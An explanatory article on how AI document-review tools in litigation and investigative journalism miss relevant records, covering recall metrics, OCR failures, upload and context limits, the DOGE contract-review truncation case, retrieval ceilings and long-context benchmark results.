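# Reliability of AI tools in investigative journalism and document review: how documents get missed and how omissions are checked

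## What a complete review of a large file means

Document review means going through a collection of records to find the ones that bear on a question. Lawyers do it before a trial, when each side has to hand its relevant emails and files to the other. Investigative reporters do it with leaks and with records that governments release. These collections have long been too large for people to read in full. No newspaper has the staff to read a million emails, and few clients would pay a law firm to do it, so both professions use software. They began with keyword search, and lawyers then added programs that learn from the lawyers' own decisions. Now large language models answer questions about a file in fluent prose with citations.

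The citations let a reader check what such an answer says, but not what it leaves out. Most of the problems with these tools arise because an answer based on 20 documents out of 100,000 can look exactly like one based on all of them.

### The file and the question

In litigation, the file is usually a production, the set of documents that one party hands over at the other's request. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, use "document" for any unit of electronic information that a party may have to produce, including text messages and scanned pages. A document is responsive if it meets the criteria in the request. "Relevant" is a little broader, but practitioners mostly use the two words interchangeably. The producing party searches its own records, and the receiving party then searches what it gets, most of which may not be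 responsive. In a US antitrust case over airline travel, one defendant handed over 3.5 million documents, of which only about 600,000 were responsive.

A leak comes with no request and often no index. The reporter may not know what words the insiders used, so keyword search alone often fails on such files (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025, *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*). In a government release, by contrast, an agency has chosen the documents and often blacked out parts of them before releasing them. Releases can run to millions of pages, as the US Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein do.

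A review can only be complete relative to the collection, wherever the documents came from. If an agency withheld a memo, the search tool did not omit it. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a corpus-bounded setting, in which the collection is the sole source of evidence and the model may not use outside knowledge. An omission is relevant material that is in the collection but missing from the result.

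How much harm an omission does depends on the request. Suppose the file comes from a chemical company after an accident.

| Request | Example | What one missed document can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | On what date did the company sign the lease? | Nothing, if another document gives the date; otherwise the tool finds no answer |
| Find-all question | Which managers received the inspection reports? | The list is short, though every name on it is right |
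| Count | How many complaints arrived in 2019? | The number is wrong |
| Summary | What went wrong at the plant? | Every sentence may stay true while the picture tilts |
| Absence claim | Nobody warned the board before June | The statement is false |

A lookup needs one good document, and no quantity of unread paper will make that document disappear. The find-all question, the count and the absence claim are statements about the whole collection. Zhu and colleagues put the find-all case in a formula. Cut the collection C into passages c, and the exact answer to a question q is

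Ans(q, C) = ⋃ Ans(q, c), taken over every c in C,

that is, the items that each passage contributes, pooled, with duplicates merged. Skip a passage and the pool can shrink but never grow, so omissions push lists and counts in one direction only. *QO-Bench* (2026), a test with 735 list questions, bears this out for systems that search first and answer afterwards: they mostly returned too few items or none at all, and padded lists were much rarer.

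Missing one document leaves a list incomplete, but it can make the answer to a question about the oldest, largest or first of something entirely wrong. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) gives the example of finding the youngest candidate in a stack of CVs. If that candidate's CV is missed, the answer will be a different person.

It is hard to judge whether a summary is complete, because someone must first decide what it had to contain. Medical researchers have done this by listing the statements an answer to each question must include and counting how many it covers, but a reporter with a new leak has no such list.

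### How a model gets at the text

Language models process text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Model providers state limits in tokens. If the documents in a file average 500 tokens, about the length of a one-page email, then 100,000 documents contain 50 million tokens.

The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at one time. A window of a million tokens would hold 2,000 of those emails, or 2% of the file. Fitting a document into the window does not guarantee that the model makes use of it, either. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reports a deliberately hard test in which each query has exactly two right documents. The best of four methods for searching inside the window put 34% of the right documents in its top two when the collection held 46 documents, and 9% when it held 10,000. (Conventional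 search did worse at every size for which there is a figure.)

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around the context window's limit by searching first. The system splits every document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the question the same way, ranks the passages by how close they are to it, and gives the top few to the model, which answers from those alone. The number of passages, usually written k, is fixed in advance. This works well for a lookup, but for a find-all question k limits how many relevant documents the model can draw on, however good the model is. If k is 20 and there are 1,000 relevant documents, the model receives passages from at most 2% of them. Raising k finds more, but *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) notes that it also lets in more noise, which then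 influences the answer.

Real systems can fall well below that ceiling. In the test collection of Zhu and colleagues, 178 of 16,294 passages (about 1.1%) contained evidence for any of the questions. Plain RAG retrieved 0.8% of the evidence it needed, largely because the questions were worded too differently from the passages that answered them. Zhu and colleagues' own method, which filters the collection in rounds and can undo a filter that proves too strict, kept 21%. Both results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. With the newer Gemini 3 Flash, the same method reached 49%, still missing about half the evidence.

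A search agent is a model that issues searches, opens documents and decides when to stop and answer. It can follow a name from one document to the next, which a single search cannot, but it still covers only a small part of a large file. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of how agents handle misleading evidence, agents had up to 100 steps, and each search returned 512-token snippets of five documents. Even if every step were a search that returned five new documents, the total would be 500, or 0.5% of a file of 100,000. It is also hard for an agent to stop at the right point, because it has to tell "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist", as Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) put it in *DeepSearchQA*. They gave agents 900 hard questions on the open web, many of which called for exhaustive lists, and the best agent returned exactly the right set of answers 66% of the time. Those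 models were from late 2025, and current ones may well do better.

### Recall, precision and richness

Much of the legal vocabulary for measuring a review goes back to *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2013). Grossman and Cormack wrote it because lawyers were using several terms for the same concept and giving some terms more than one meaning. The measures themselves are older and come from information retrieval.

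A file has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. A tool returns 900 documents, and 700 of those are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| Not returned | 300 | 98,800 | 99,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 relevant ones, and a tool returns 900 documents, of which 700 are relevant. Richness is the share of the collection that is relevant, which is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the tool found, which is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, which is 700 out of 900, or about 78%.

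A fourth measure, accuracy, is the share of all decisions that were right, and it makes the review look much better than the other three do. The tool was right about the 700 relevant documents it returned and the 98,800 irrelevant ones it left out, so its accuracy is 99.5%, even though it missed three in every ten relevant documents. A tool that returned nothing would be right about all 99,000 irrelevant documents, so its accuracy would be 99.0%, only half a percentage point lower.

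This happens in published evaluations. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a test of language models that screened medical papers for a systematic review, a survey meant to cover every relevant study. Of the 4,496 papers, 172 were relevant. One model had an accuracy of 96.17% but found none of them. Another found 82, with 281 false alarms, and had an accuracy of 91.80%. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the model that missed every relevant paper. Madeyski and colleagues prefer to report "lost evidence", which is one minus recall. In the 100,000-document example it is 30%.

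Precision misleads more subtly because users can see it in the results. Someone who opens the 900 returned documents sees that nearly four in five are relevant and concludes that the search went well. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the records of a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Their precision was 79%, almost the same as in the example, but their recall was 20%.

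There is a trade-off between recall and precision. Returning all 100,000 documents gives a recall of 100% but a precision of 1%. Which measure to favour depends on the work. *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, a section of a standard textbook from 2008, contrasts web surfers, who want a good first page and do not care what else exists, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who will accept many irrelevant documents to get nearly all the relevant ones. Reporters looking for a first lead are closer to web surfers, but if they want to print that something never happened, they need nearly every relevant document, as paralegals do.

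Recall also affects how likely the requests in the first table are to succeed. Suppose each relevant document has a 70% chance of being found, independently of the others. If ten documents mention a warning to the board, the chance of missing all ten is 0.3 to the tenth power, about six in a million, so a false "nobody warned the board" is very unlikely. If only one document mentions it, the chance of missing it is 30%. A list of ten items would be complete only about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). Independence is an optimistic assumption, since documents that share unusual vocabulary or come from the same bad scan tend to be missed together.

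In a real file, nobody would know that the tool had missed 300 relevant documents. Reviewers would have to estimate the number, typically by sampling the 99,100 documents the tool set aside. The total of 1,000 relevant documents also depends on who judges relevance, because competent people disagree about which documents are relevant.

### Not processed, misjudged, invented

The 300 missing documents may have been missed for different reasons. Suppose the tool never processed 20,000 of the 100,000 files, because of an upload limit or unreadable scans. Its coverage, the share of the collection that it processed, is then 80%. If the relevant documents are spread evenly, 200 of them are among the unprocessed files. The tool processed the other 800, recognised 700 as relevant and missed 100. A better model might find some of those 100, but none of the 200 in the unprocessed files.

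Reviewers therefore also need to specify the stage at which they measured recall. Measured only on the documents the tool processed, recall is 700 out of 800, or 87.5%, but that isn't the recall for the whole file. Grossman and Cormack make the same distinction for keyword searches. "Search-term recall" counts the relevant documents that the keywords match, while "end-to-end recall" counts those that also remain after human review. Coverage can also overstate how much was reviewed, because a RAG system may have indexed all 100,000 documents but given the model passages from only 20.

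Misjudging includes cases where the model receives the right passage but leaves it out of the answer. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), the study behind the must-have statements, classifies these cases as "supported but missed", separate from content that the search never retrieved. Both models in that study gave less complete answers with retrieval than without it.

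Hallucination, a statement by a model that its sources do not support, is a different failure and gets most of the attention. A reader can at least check such a statement by looking for its source. Hagar and colleagues ran small models on 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen. In the reports from one of them, Qwen 3 14B, cited passages supported 98% of the claims, every citation led to a real passage, and the model had addressed every point in its own search plan. Yet the searches in this collection kept mostly to building plans and permits and overlooked side material that might have been valuable. None of the study's measures could have detected this, because the study judged support, citations and hallucinations from text the model wrote, and plan adherence from the model's own plan.

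Having a second model do the check does not solve this, at least when it is told only to look for problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judging model scored flawed notes of medical consultations below intact ones. The intact notes were reference notes repaired against the transcripts, and each flawed copy had a single flaw. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing one, where 0.5 is chance, even though the judges had the full transcript. The lead author works for an evaluation company, though the benchmark is public. *AbsenceBench* (2025) also treats noticing a gap as a separate ability from recalling what is present, and found that models did poorly at it. A judge that sees only the answer and its cited passages is in an even worse position, because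 the missing document is in neither.

In a harder case, a reporter asks when the chemical company's directors learned that a valve was failing. The tool answers that they first learned in June, and cites the board minutes and two emails, which are all genuine and record the June discussion. But the 300 missed documents include a March memo to the directors about the valve.

The answer is wrong, even though none of its citations is invented and its precision is perfect. Recall counts every document equally, so finding the memo would have raised it only from 70% to 70.1%. Gupta and colleagues score the items on their lists the same way and leave weighting by importance to future work. The error is in the word "first". Showing that the directors discussed the valve in June takes only a lookup, and the minutes prove it. But saying that they *first* learned of it in June is an absence claim about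 every earlier document in the file, and no set of citations to June documents can support it. A fact-checker who opens all three sources will probably still let the sentence pass.

The answer leaves out the March memo, and the reporter can't tell why from the answer alone. The memo may have been an unreadable scan, or the model may have received it and left it out as unimportant. The reporter needs a record of which documents the tool processed, and what it did with each, to know whether to repair the file or run the question again.

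## Documents the model never receives

Several programs handle a file between the upload and the prompt. One turns scans into text, another may reject files that are too big, a third splits the remaining documents into passages and indexes them, and a search picks a few of those passages for the model. Each program receives only what the previous one passed on, so losses compound. If five steps each pass on 95% of the relevant documents they receive, only about 77% reach the model.

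### Scans, pictures and keywords

A scanned page is an image, so its text can't be searched until optical character recognition (OCR) software converts it into characters. OCR makes mistakes that a human reader would hardly notice but that cause searches for exact words to fail.

In the Mauritius Leaks of 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists shared with reporters around the world some 200,000 documents that a whistleblower had leaked from a Mauritian law firm. The lead reporter wanted more copies of a tax form that the team called the CTX return. Quartz, a news site that built search software for the project, found that OCR had turned "CTX Return" in one document into "C'I'X Return", reading the T as an I between two apostrophes. Anyone searching for the correct name would have missed that document.

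Quartz used doc2vec, a program that places each document in a 100-dimensional space so that documents with similar wording lie close together. One garbled phrase barely changes a long document's position, so the program may find a tax return whose title is unreadable. To test this, the journalist who built the system deleted a phrase from 14 returns that had originally been found by searching for it, then asked the program for the documents most similar to another known return. All 14 were in the top 53 results, and 11 were in the top 26. Many of the other high-ranking documents were CTX returns that the journalist had not seen.

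This is good evidence that the method works on different wording, but weaker evidence that it works on bad scans. A search for an exact phrase had originally found those 14 returns, so OCR must have read at least that phrase correctly. Quartz conceded that it could not confirm whether it had found every return, since nobody knew how many the leak contained.

An AI tool can miss text in an image because it never receives the image. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise does not process images embedded in files other than PDFs, so it would miss a photographed letter pasted into a Word document. Anthropic's Claude also takes only the text from such files. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude analyses text and images in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in those of 101 to 1,000 pages. It might therefore get nothing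 from a 150-page scan with no text layer. Anthropic does not say whether Claude runs OCR on such a file, so it is safer to run it before uploading.

Google renamed its research tool NotebookLM as Gemini Notebook in July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*). The tool leaves out footnotes and comments when it imports Google files, according to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*. In a draft contract, the comments may be what a reporter is looking for. Pinpoint, Google's document search tool for journalists and academics, is more thorough with PDFs. It runs OCR on all their content, including handwriting and text in embedded images, according to Google's *Supported file types*, but this does not prevent misreadings like the one in Mauritius.

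Legible documents may also never reach an AI tool. Lawyers often use keywords to cut a collection down before review, and they have fought over this practice in court. Any relevant document the keywords miss lowers end-to-end recall, however well the model judges the rest. Keywords miss documents whose authors used other words, as well as documents in which OCR garbled the right words.

### Upload limits

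Chat assistants' upload limits suit a small project better than a leak. The table lists the limits shown on the makers' help pages in 2026, but these limits change often. The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, the Gemini figures from Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps*, and the Pinpoint figures from Google's *About Pinpoint* and *Pinpoint for Professionals*.

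| Tool | Number of files | Size | Warnings the maker describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80 every three hours; 5 to 40 per project, depending on the plan | 512 MB and 2 million tokens per document | Error when storage is full; none for a document that reaches the model in part |
| Claude | 20 per chat; any number in a project | In a chat, 500 MB per file and 1,000 pages per PDF; in a project, 30 MB per file | Error for a PDF that is too long; indicator when a project switches to retrieval |
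| Gemini | 10 per prompt | 100 MB per file, more for video | Notice that the uploads may be too large |
| Gemini Notebook | 50 per notebook on the free plan | 500,000 words or 200 MB per source | None when it answers from selected passages |
| Pinpoint | 200,000 per collection | 1 GB in total, or 100 GB for approved journalists and academics | Warning and explanation for each file that fails |

Uploading 100,000 documents to ChatGPT one by one would take 3,750 hours, or 156 days, at 80 files every three hours. The largest ChatGPT project would hold 40 of those documents. Uploading them all to Gemini would take 10,000 prompts.

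Users can get around the limit on the number of files by merging documents. A collection of 100,000 one-page emails, about 50 million tokens, would fit within OpenAI's limits as 40 merged files of 1.25 million tokens each. But merging only gets the text into storage, and the model still receives a small part of it at a time.

Pinpoint is the only one of the five with limits meant for a collection of this size, but the standard account is probably too small. Its 1 GB works out to 10 KB per document, and a single scanned page is usually far larger. A professional account allows 1 MB per document and up to 240,000 uploads a day.

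Ordinary documents also fill the context window quickly. To test how often three AI tools hallucinated, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, collected 300 documents on the US fight over banning TikTok, almost all of them news articles and legal documents. They came to about 923,000 tokens, an average of nearly 3,100 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro could fit them all in its window of a million tokens, filling more than 92% of it. At the same average length, 100,000 documents would come to about 308 million tokens, enough to fill more than 300 such windows.

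In that study, the researchers did not test ChatGPT on the full set of 300 documents because its projects held at most 100 in August 2025. OpenAI now lists a limit of 25 files per project for the same subscription.

Several of Anthropic's newest models also have windows of a million tokens, according to the company's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. When a long conversation approaches the limit, Claude can summarise earlier messages to make room. It keeps the full history and can refer back to it, but a document it received in full may later be in its window only as a summary.

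### Files that get through in part

Users can see when a tool rejects a file, but it is harder to notice when the tool accepts a file and passes only part of it to the model.

According to OpenAI's guidance, ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly into the prompt. If a single document is longer than that, the model gets the first 110,000 tokens, and the rest goes only to a search index. For a document of 500,000 tokens, 78% of the text stays outside the prompt. The guidance still refers to some older models, and OpenAI says it may change.

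If several documents together exceed the limit, ChatGPT divides 55,000 tokens equally among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each document remains. With one report of 200,000 tokens and nine memos of 10,000 each, every document gets 5,500 tokens in the first round. In the second, the report gets about 45,500 more and each memo about 1,050. The model therefore receives about a quarter of the report and two-thirds of each memo.

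The missing parts are still in the search index, but the GPT-series models covered in OpenAI's guidance search it only once per prompt. The o-series models, which reason at greater length, typically search two or three times. OpenAI warns that the approach works for specific questions but can perform poorly on summaries of very large documents or comparisons of several large files. Its sample instructions for making answers easier to check tell the model to reply "No information found" if it cannot find the answer in the document. A user could easily take that reply to cover the whole document, when the model may have received only the opening pages and the results of one search.

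Google and Anthropic do more to warn users of their chat assistants. Gemini displays the message "Your uploads may be too large for the best results", and Google explains that answers may not take all the content into account if it exceeds the window. Claude's projects switch to retrieval automatically when their contents approach the window's limit, and an indicator shows that this has happened. Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects* (2026) puts the gain in capacity at up to tenfold and promises the same quality of answers. (Anthropic's upload page still requires a project's contents to fit the window.)

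Anthropic gives no measurements to support the promise about quality. It may hold for lookups, but it seems unlikely to hold for find-all questions, since the model now receives selected passages instead of everything. The extra capacity is also small compared with the size of a leak. Ten windows of a million tokens each would hold about 3,250 documents as long as those in the TikTok collection, or 3% of a leak of 100,000 documents.

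When a notebook has many sources, Gemini Notebook retrieves the material that seems most relevant and answers from that, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. The same page warns that the tool sometimes cannot answer because a source contains language about violence or sex that triggers a safety flag, which could matter for court files on abuse. If a source in Google Drive becomes inaccessible, it still counts towards the notebook's limit, but the answers no longer draw on it.

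Pinpoint gives a warning and an explanation for each file it fails to process, according to Google's *Managing collections and documents*. Processing takes up to 24 hours, and files become available one by one, according to Google's *Get started with your own collection*. A search run before processing finishes may therefore cover only part of the collection.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

A programmer may also truncate documents deliberately. In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, told ProPublica that the Department of Veterans Affairs had 90,000 contracts. He wrote a script that used an OpenAI model to assess whether each one was "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel it.

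ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and published the instructions to the model. The version reprinted in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* includes only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, with a comment that this is "to stay within token limits". ProPublica puts this at about 2,500 words, but at six characters per word, counting spaces, it would be closer to 1,700. The script sent each contract to the model twice, first to extract basic facts such as its value and then to decide whether it was munchable. ProPublica confirmed that the same limit applied both times. The model would receive less than 7% of a 50-page contract with 3,000 characters per page.

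Experts were puzzled because OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had a contract for.

One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients. The model filled in every field with "not found" and still declared the contract munchable, reasoning that it was "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. ProPublica does not say where this description appears in the contract, and a failure to extract any text would have produced the same result as the cut at 10,000 characters. In either case, the model treated information missing from its input as missing from the contract.

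Truncation probably also made the tool miss contracts it should have flagged. Its instructions were to cancel contracts related to diversity programmes, but it flagged very few on those grounds. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information is very unlikely to appear in the first few pages.

The instructions also left important terms undefined, and the model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. These other problems make it impossible to tell how many of its wrong decisions came from truncation. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The department had cancelled some 600 contracts by the time the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) described the case. Lavingia said he knew that others would vet his list before any final decision. Vetting could save a wrongly flagged contract, but the vetters would have had no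 reason to open one that the tool missed because the relevant clause was on page 30.

### Passages that lose their context

Splitting documents for retrieval causes a different kind of loss, because it separates passages from their context. Suppose the March memo names the plant and the directors on its first page, and its second page says only that "the valve failed again on Tuesday". If the index stores the pages separately, a question about what the directors knew may not match the second page, which mentions neither the plant nor the directors. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes this loss of context as a frequent reason RAG systems fail to find relevant information.

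Keeping documents whole can also hide relevant pages, as Quartz found in its Mauritius investigation. A company's financial statements might take up three pages of a 160-page PDF full of bank paperwork, and doc2vec would place the PDF based mostly on the other 157. So Quartz also cut the documents into overlapping 1,000-word slices, with every word in exactly two slices. This worked fairly well. It turned up one set of financial statements that began on page 35 of an agreement about access to an investment fund, inside an attachment to an attachment, where few reporters would have looked. The slice length was somewhat arbitrary, and Quartz thought 500 words might have been better. Anyone who merges thousands of emails to get under an upload limit creates the same problem and then depends on the tool's slicing to undo it.

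### The retrieval ceiling

After these steps, the search ranks the remaining passages and sends only the top few (k) to the model. This limits how complete the answer to a find-all question can be. If 1,000 documents are relevant and k is 50, the model can receive passages from at most 5% of them, or 2.5% if the 50 passages come from only 25 documents.

The ranking can also leave out relevant documents when the results list has plenty of room for them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test with 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Each question combines several clues, and student annotators spent more than 400 hours verifying which documents supported the answers. Each question has an average of 6.1 of these evidence documents, so a list of 100 results can normally hold them all.

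The researchers used each full question as the query and compared five ways of ranking documents. One was BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The other four were embedding models, which produce the lists of numbers that RAG systems compare.

| Retriever | Evidence in top 5 | Evidence in top 100 | Evidence in top 1,000 |
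|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-Embed-0.6B | 6.2% | 26.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-Embed-4B | 9.8% | 40.2% | 71.8% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 12.2% | 43.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% |

Even the best retriever put less than half the evidence in its top 100 documents. Longer lists capture more of it, but they soon become too long for the model. The documents average almost 5,200 words, so a list of 1,000 would take more than five million tokens and still miss nearly a quarter of the evidence.

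These figures exaggerate the problem for everyday use. A long question with several clues makes a poor query, especially for keyword ranking, and a person would break it up into separate searches. But 100,000 documents is a small collection by the standards of recent leaks and releases. When Chen and colleagues added other web pages, bringing the total to almost 9.8 million, the best retriever's share in the top 100 fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. BM25 improved to 8.0%, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is. Nobody had checked the added pages for relevance, so some of the apparent decline may come from counting useful pages as wrong.

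Search agents do much better because they can rephrase their queries and search again. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question. With the best embedding model, it found 79% of the evidence and answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% and 56% with BM25. But these agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, the answer came later than that in every document that contained it. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35% to 44%.

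GPT-4.1 answered 15% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, 35% with the best embedding model, and 93% when it was given all the evidence documents directly. Missing evidence does not explain the whole difference, because the last test also removed the misleading documents that a search returns. But the 93% score indicates that misreading the evidence was not the main cause of the model's errors when it had to search.

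Researchers have since designed retrievers specifically for agents. *AgentIR* (2026) presents one that uses both the query and the agent's reasoning before the search. But a newer retriever doesn't guarantee high recall. In four set-ups that *AgentIR* reports for a competing retriever, Agentic-R, the agents gathered only 46% to 52% of the evidence in roughly 30 searches per question.

Newer studies also distinguish between documents that a search returns and documents that the agent opens. *ITER* (2026) measures recall separately for the two, and *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) adds a middle stage for documents that the agent previews. A reporter who reads "the agent searched 100,000 documents" in a tool's description should ask whether the search only returned those documents or the agent also previewed or opened them.

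Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, did away with the ranked list altogether. Their agent searches the raw files with command-line tools such as grep, which finds every line that contains a given string of characters. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 69% to 80% and cut the cost of the test from $1,440 to $1,016. (A different paper with the same main title, *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), kept the embedding models and found that letting an agent use them roughly halved the gap between weak and strong ones.)

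The improvement is less useful to someone who needs every relevant document. Li and colleagues found that it came more from searching for exact details within the documents the agent reached than from reaching more of the documents that contained the answers. Grep also depends on the characters being right. An agent that searches for "CTX Return" will miss "C'I'X Return", just as a reporter would, unless it also tries the misspelling.

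## Material a model overlooks in text it has received

Even when a document has been scanned correctly, uploaded in full and retrieved by the search, the model may fail to use it once it is in the context window. How often this happens depends on the question. The best new models can find one passage in a text as long as several novels, but models have done much worse on tests that require finding or counting every item of a certain kind.

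### Finding one passage

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that models answered best when the relevant passage came near the beginning or end of the input, and worse when it came in the middle. Those models are long out of date, and for simple questions the effect had mostly gone by 2025. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on versions of the "needle in a haystack" task, in which researchers plant a sentence (the needle) in a long text and ask a question that only this sentence answers. It tried 11 positions for the needle and found no notable difference between them.

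Length still mattered. Chroma kept the question and the needle the same and added only irrelevant text, and accuracy fell as the input grew. (Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has an interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable, but it published its code.)

As inputs grew longer, accuracy fell faster when the needle, the passage the model had to find, was worded less like the question. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, ranging from close to much looser in wording. On short inputs, the better models handled even the loosely worded needles, so those needles weren't too hard in themselves. This matters for leaked emails, where a reporter may ask about bribes that the senders called "the usual arrangement".

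Models were also less accurate when the text contained sentences that nearly matched the answer. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. Chroma then added near-matches, such as the best advice from a professor and the worst advice from the classmate. One near-match lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. When uncertain, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Real files contain many near-matches, because people send drafts, forward emails and discuss the same subject in several meetings.

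Chroma also ran a more realistic test, with 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. The evidence was the same both times, so any difference came from the surrounding text. Every model did much better on the short version. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the chat history did not give the dates.

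Models have improved a great deal since then, at least on a test called MRCR. The model is given a long conversation in which a user makes several nearly identical requests, such as for a poem on the same topic each time, and has to reproduce the reply to one of them, say the fifth. The scores below are for the test's second version. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, the Gemini scores from the trade magazine Research & Development World, and the GPT scores from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest flagship model. The Opus 4.7 score is second-hand, from the how-to site allthings.how.

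| Model | Input length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 128,000 | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 million | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

Astra also scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote that OpenAI may have solved a long-standing problem. That seems about right for finding a single passage, though OpenAI ran the test itself and reports the best score across effort settings. Someone using ChatGPT on its default setting may get worse results.

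If the second-hand figure is correct, the score fell by more than half from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, even as the model got better at coding. A newsroom whose tool switches to a newer model could lose recall without noticing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 doesn't show whether the score recovered, because its long-context section reports only a different test, ProgramBench.

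### Collecting many

The scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the "eight-needle" version of MRCR. The conversation contains eight similar passages, but the model only has to return one of them, whereas a find-all question would require all eight.

How much text a model can handle depends on the task, so a single figure for it would be misleading. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one model on three tasks. The model retrieved planted facts perfectly in inputs of up to 28,000 tokens, and it scored at least 90% at combining independent facts. But on problems where each of six steps depended on the one before, as when a reporter follows money through six shell companies, its accuracy had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

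*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models answer questions about a whole collection. The test fills the context window with short items, such as text messages or app reviews, each with a date and a user number. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,100 text messages. The questions resemble those a reporter might ask about a file of complaints, such as which category is the most common, how many items belong to it, and whether it became more common after a certain date. Each item was easy to judge on its own because Bertsch and colleagues had removed those that two weaker models both got wrong.

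| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 47% | 23% |

The scoring is lenient, giving 75% of the credit for a count that is off by one and 42% for a count that is off by three.

Bertsch and colleagues tested where the errors came from by writing the correct category next to every item, so that the models only had to pick out the right items and add them up. The four models' scores rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points. Most of the errors therefore came from picking out and adding up items rather than from misjudging single ones. An editor who spot-checks a model's individual decisions could find them all correct even though the total is wrong.

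The second half of the test uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans have counted the dice rolls and spells by hand, which provides a reliable answer key. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65% on one episode and 54% on three, while GPT-5 fell from 59% to 37%.

Studies from 2026 show the same decline, mostly in smaller or open models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models questions such as how many contracts expire this quarter. Qwen3-Next-80B answered 93% correctly when given 32,000 tokens of documents and 60% when given 200,000. GLM-4.6 fell from 87% to 20% over the same range. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), a model had to count events in logs that it could see in full. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 80% as the average number of events rose from 14 to 53.

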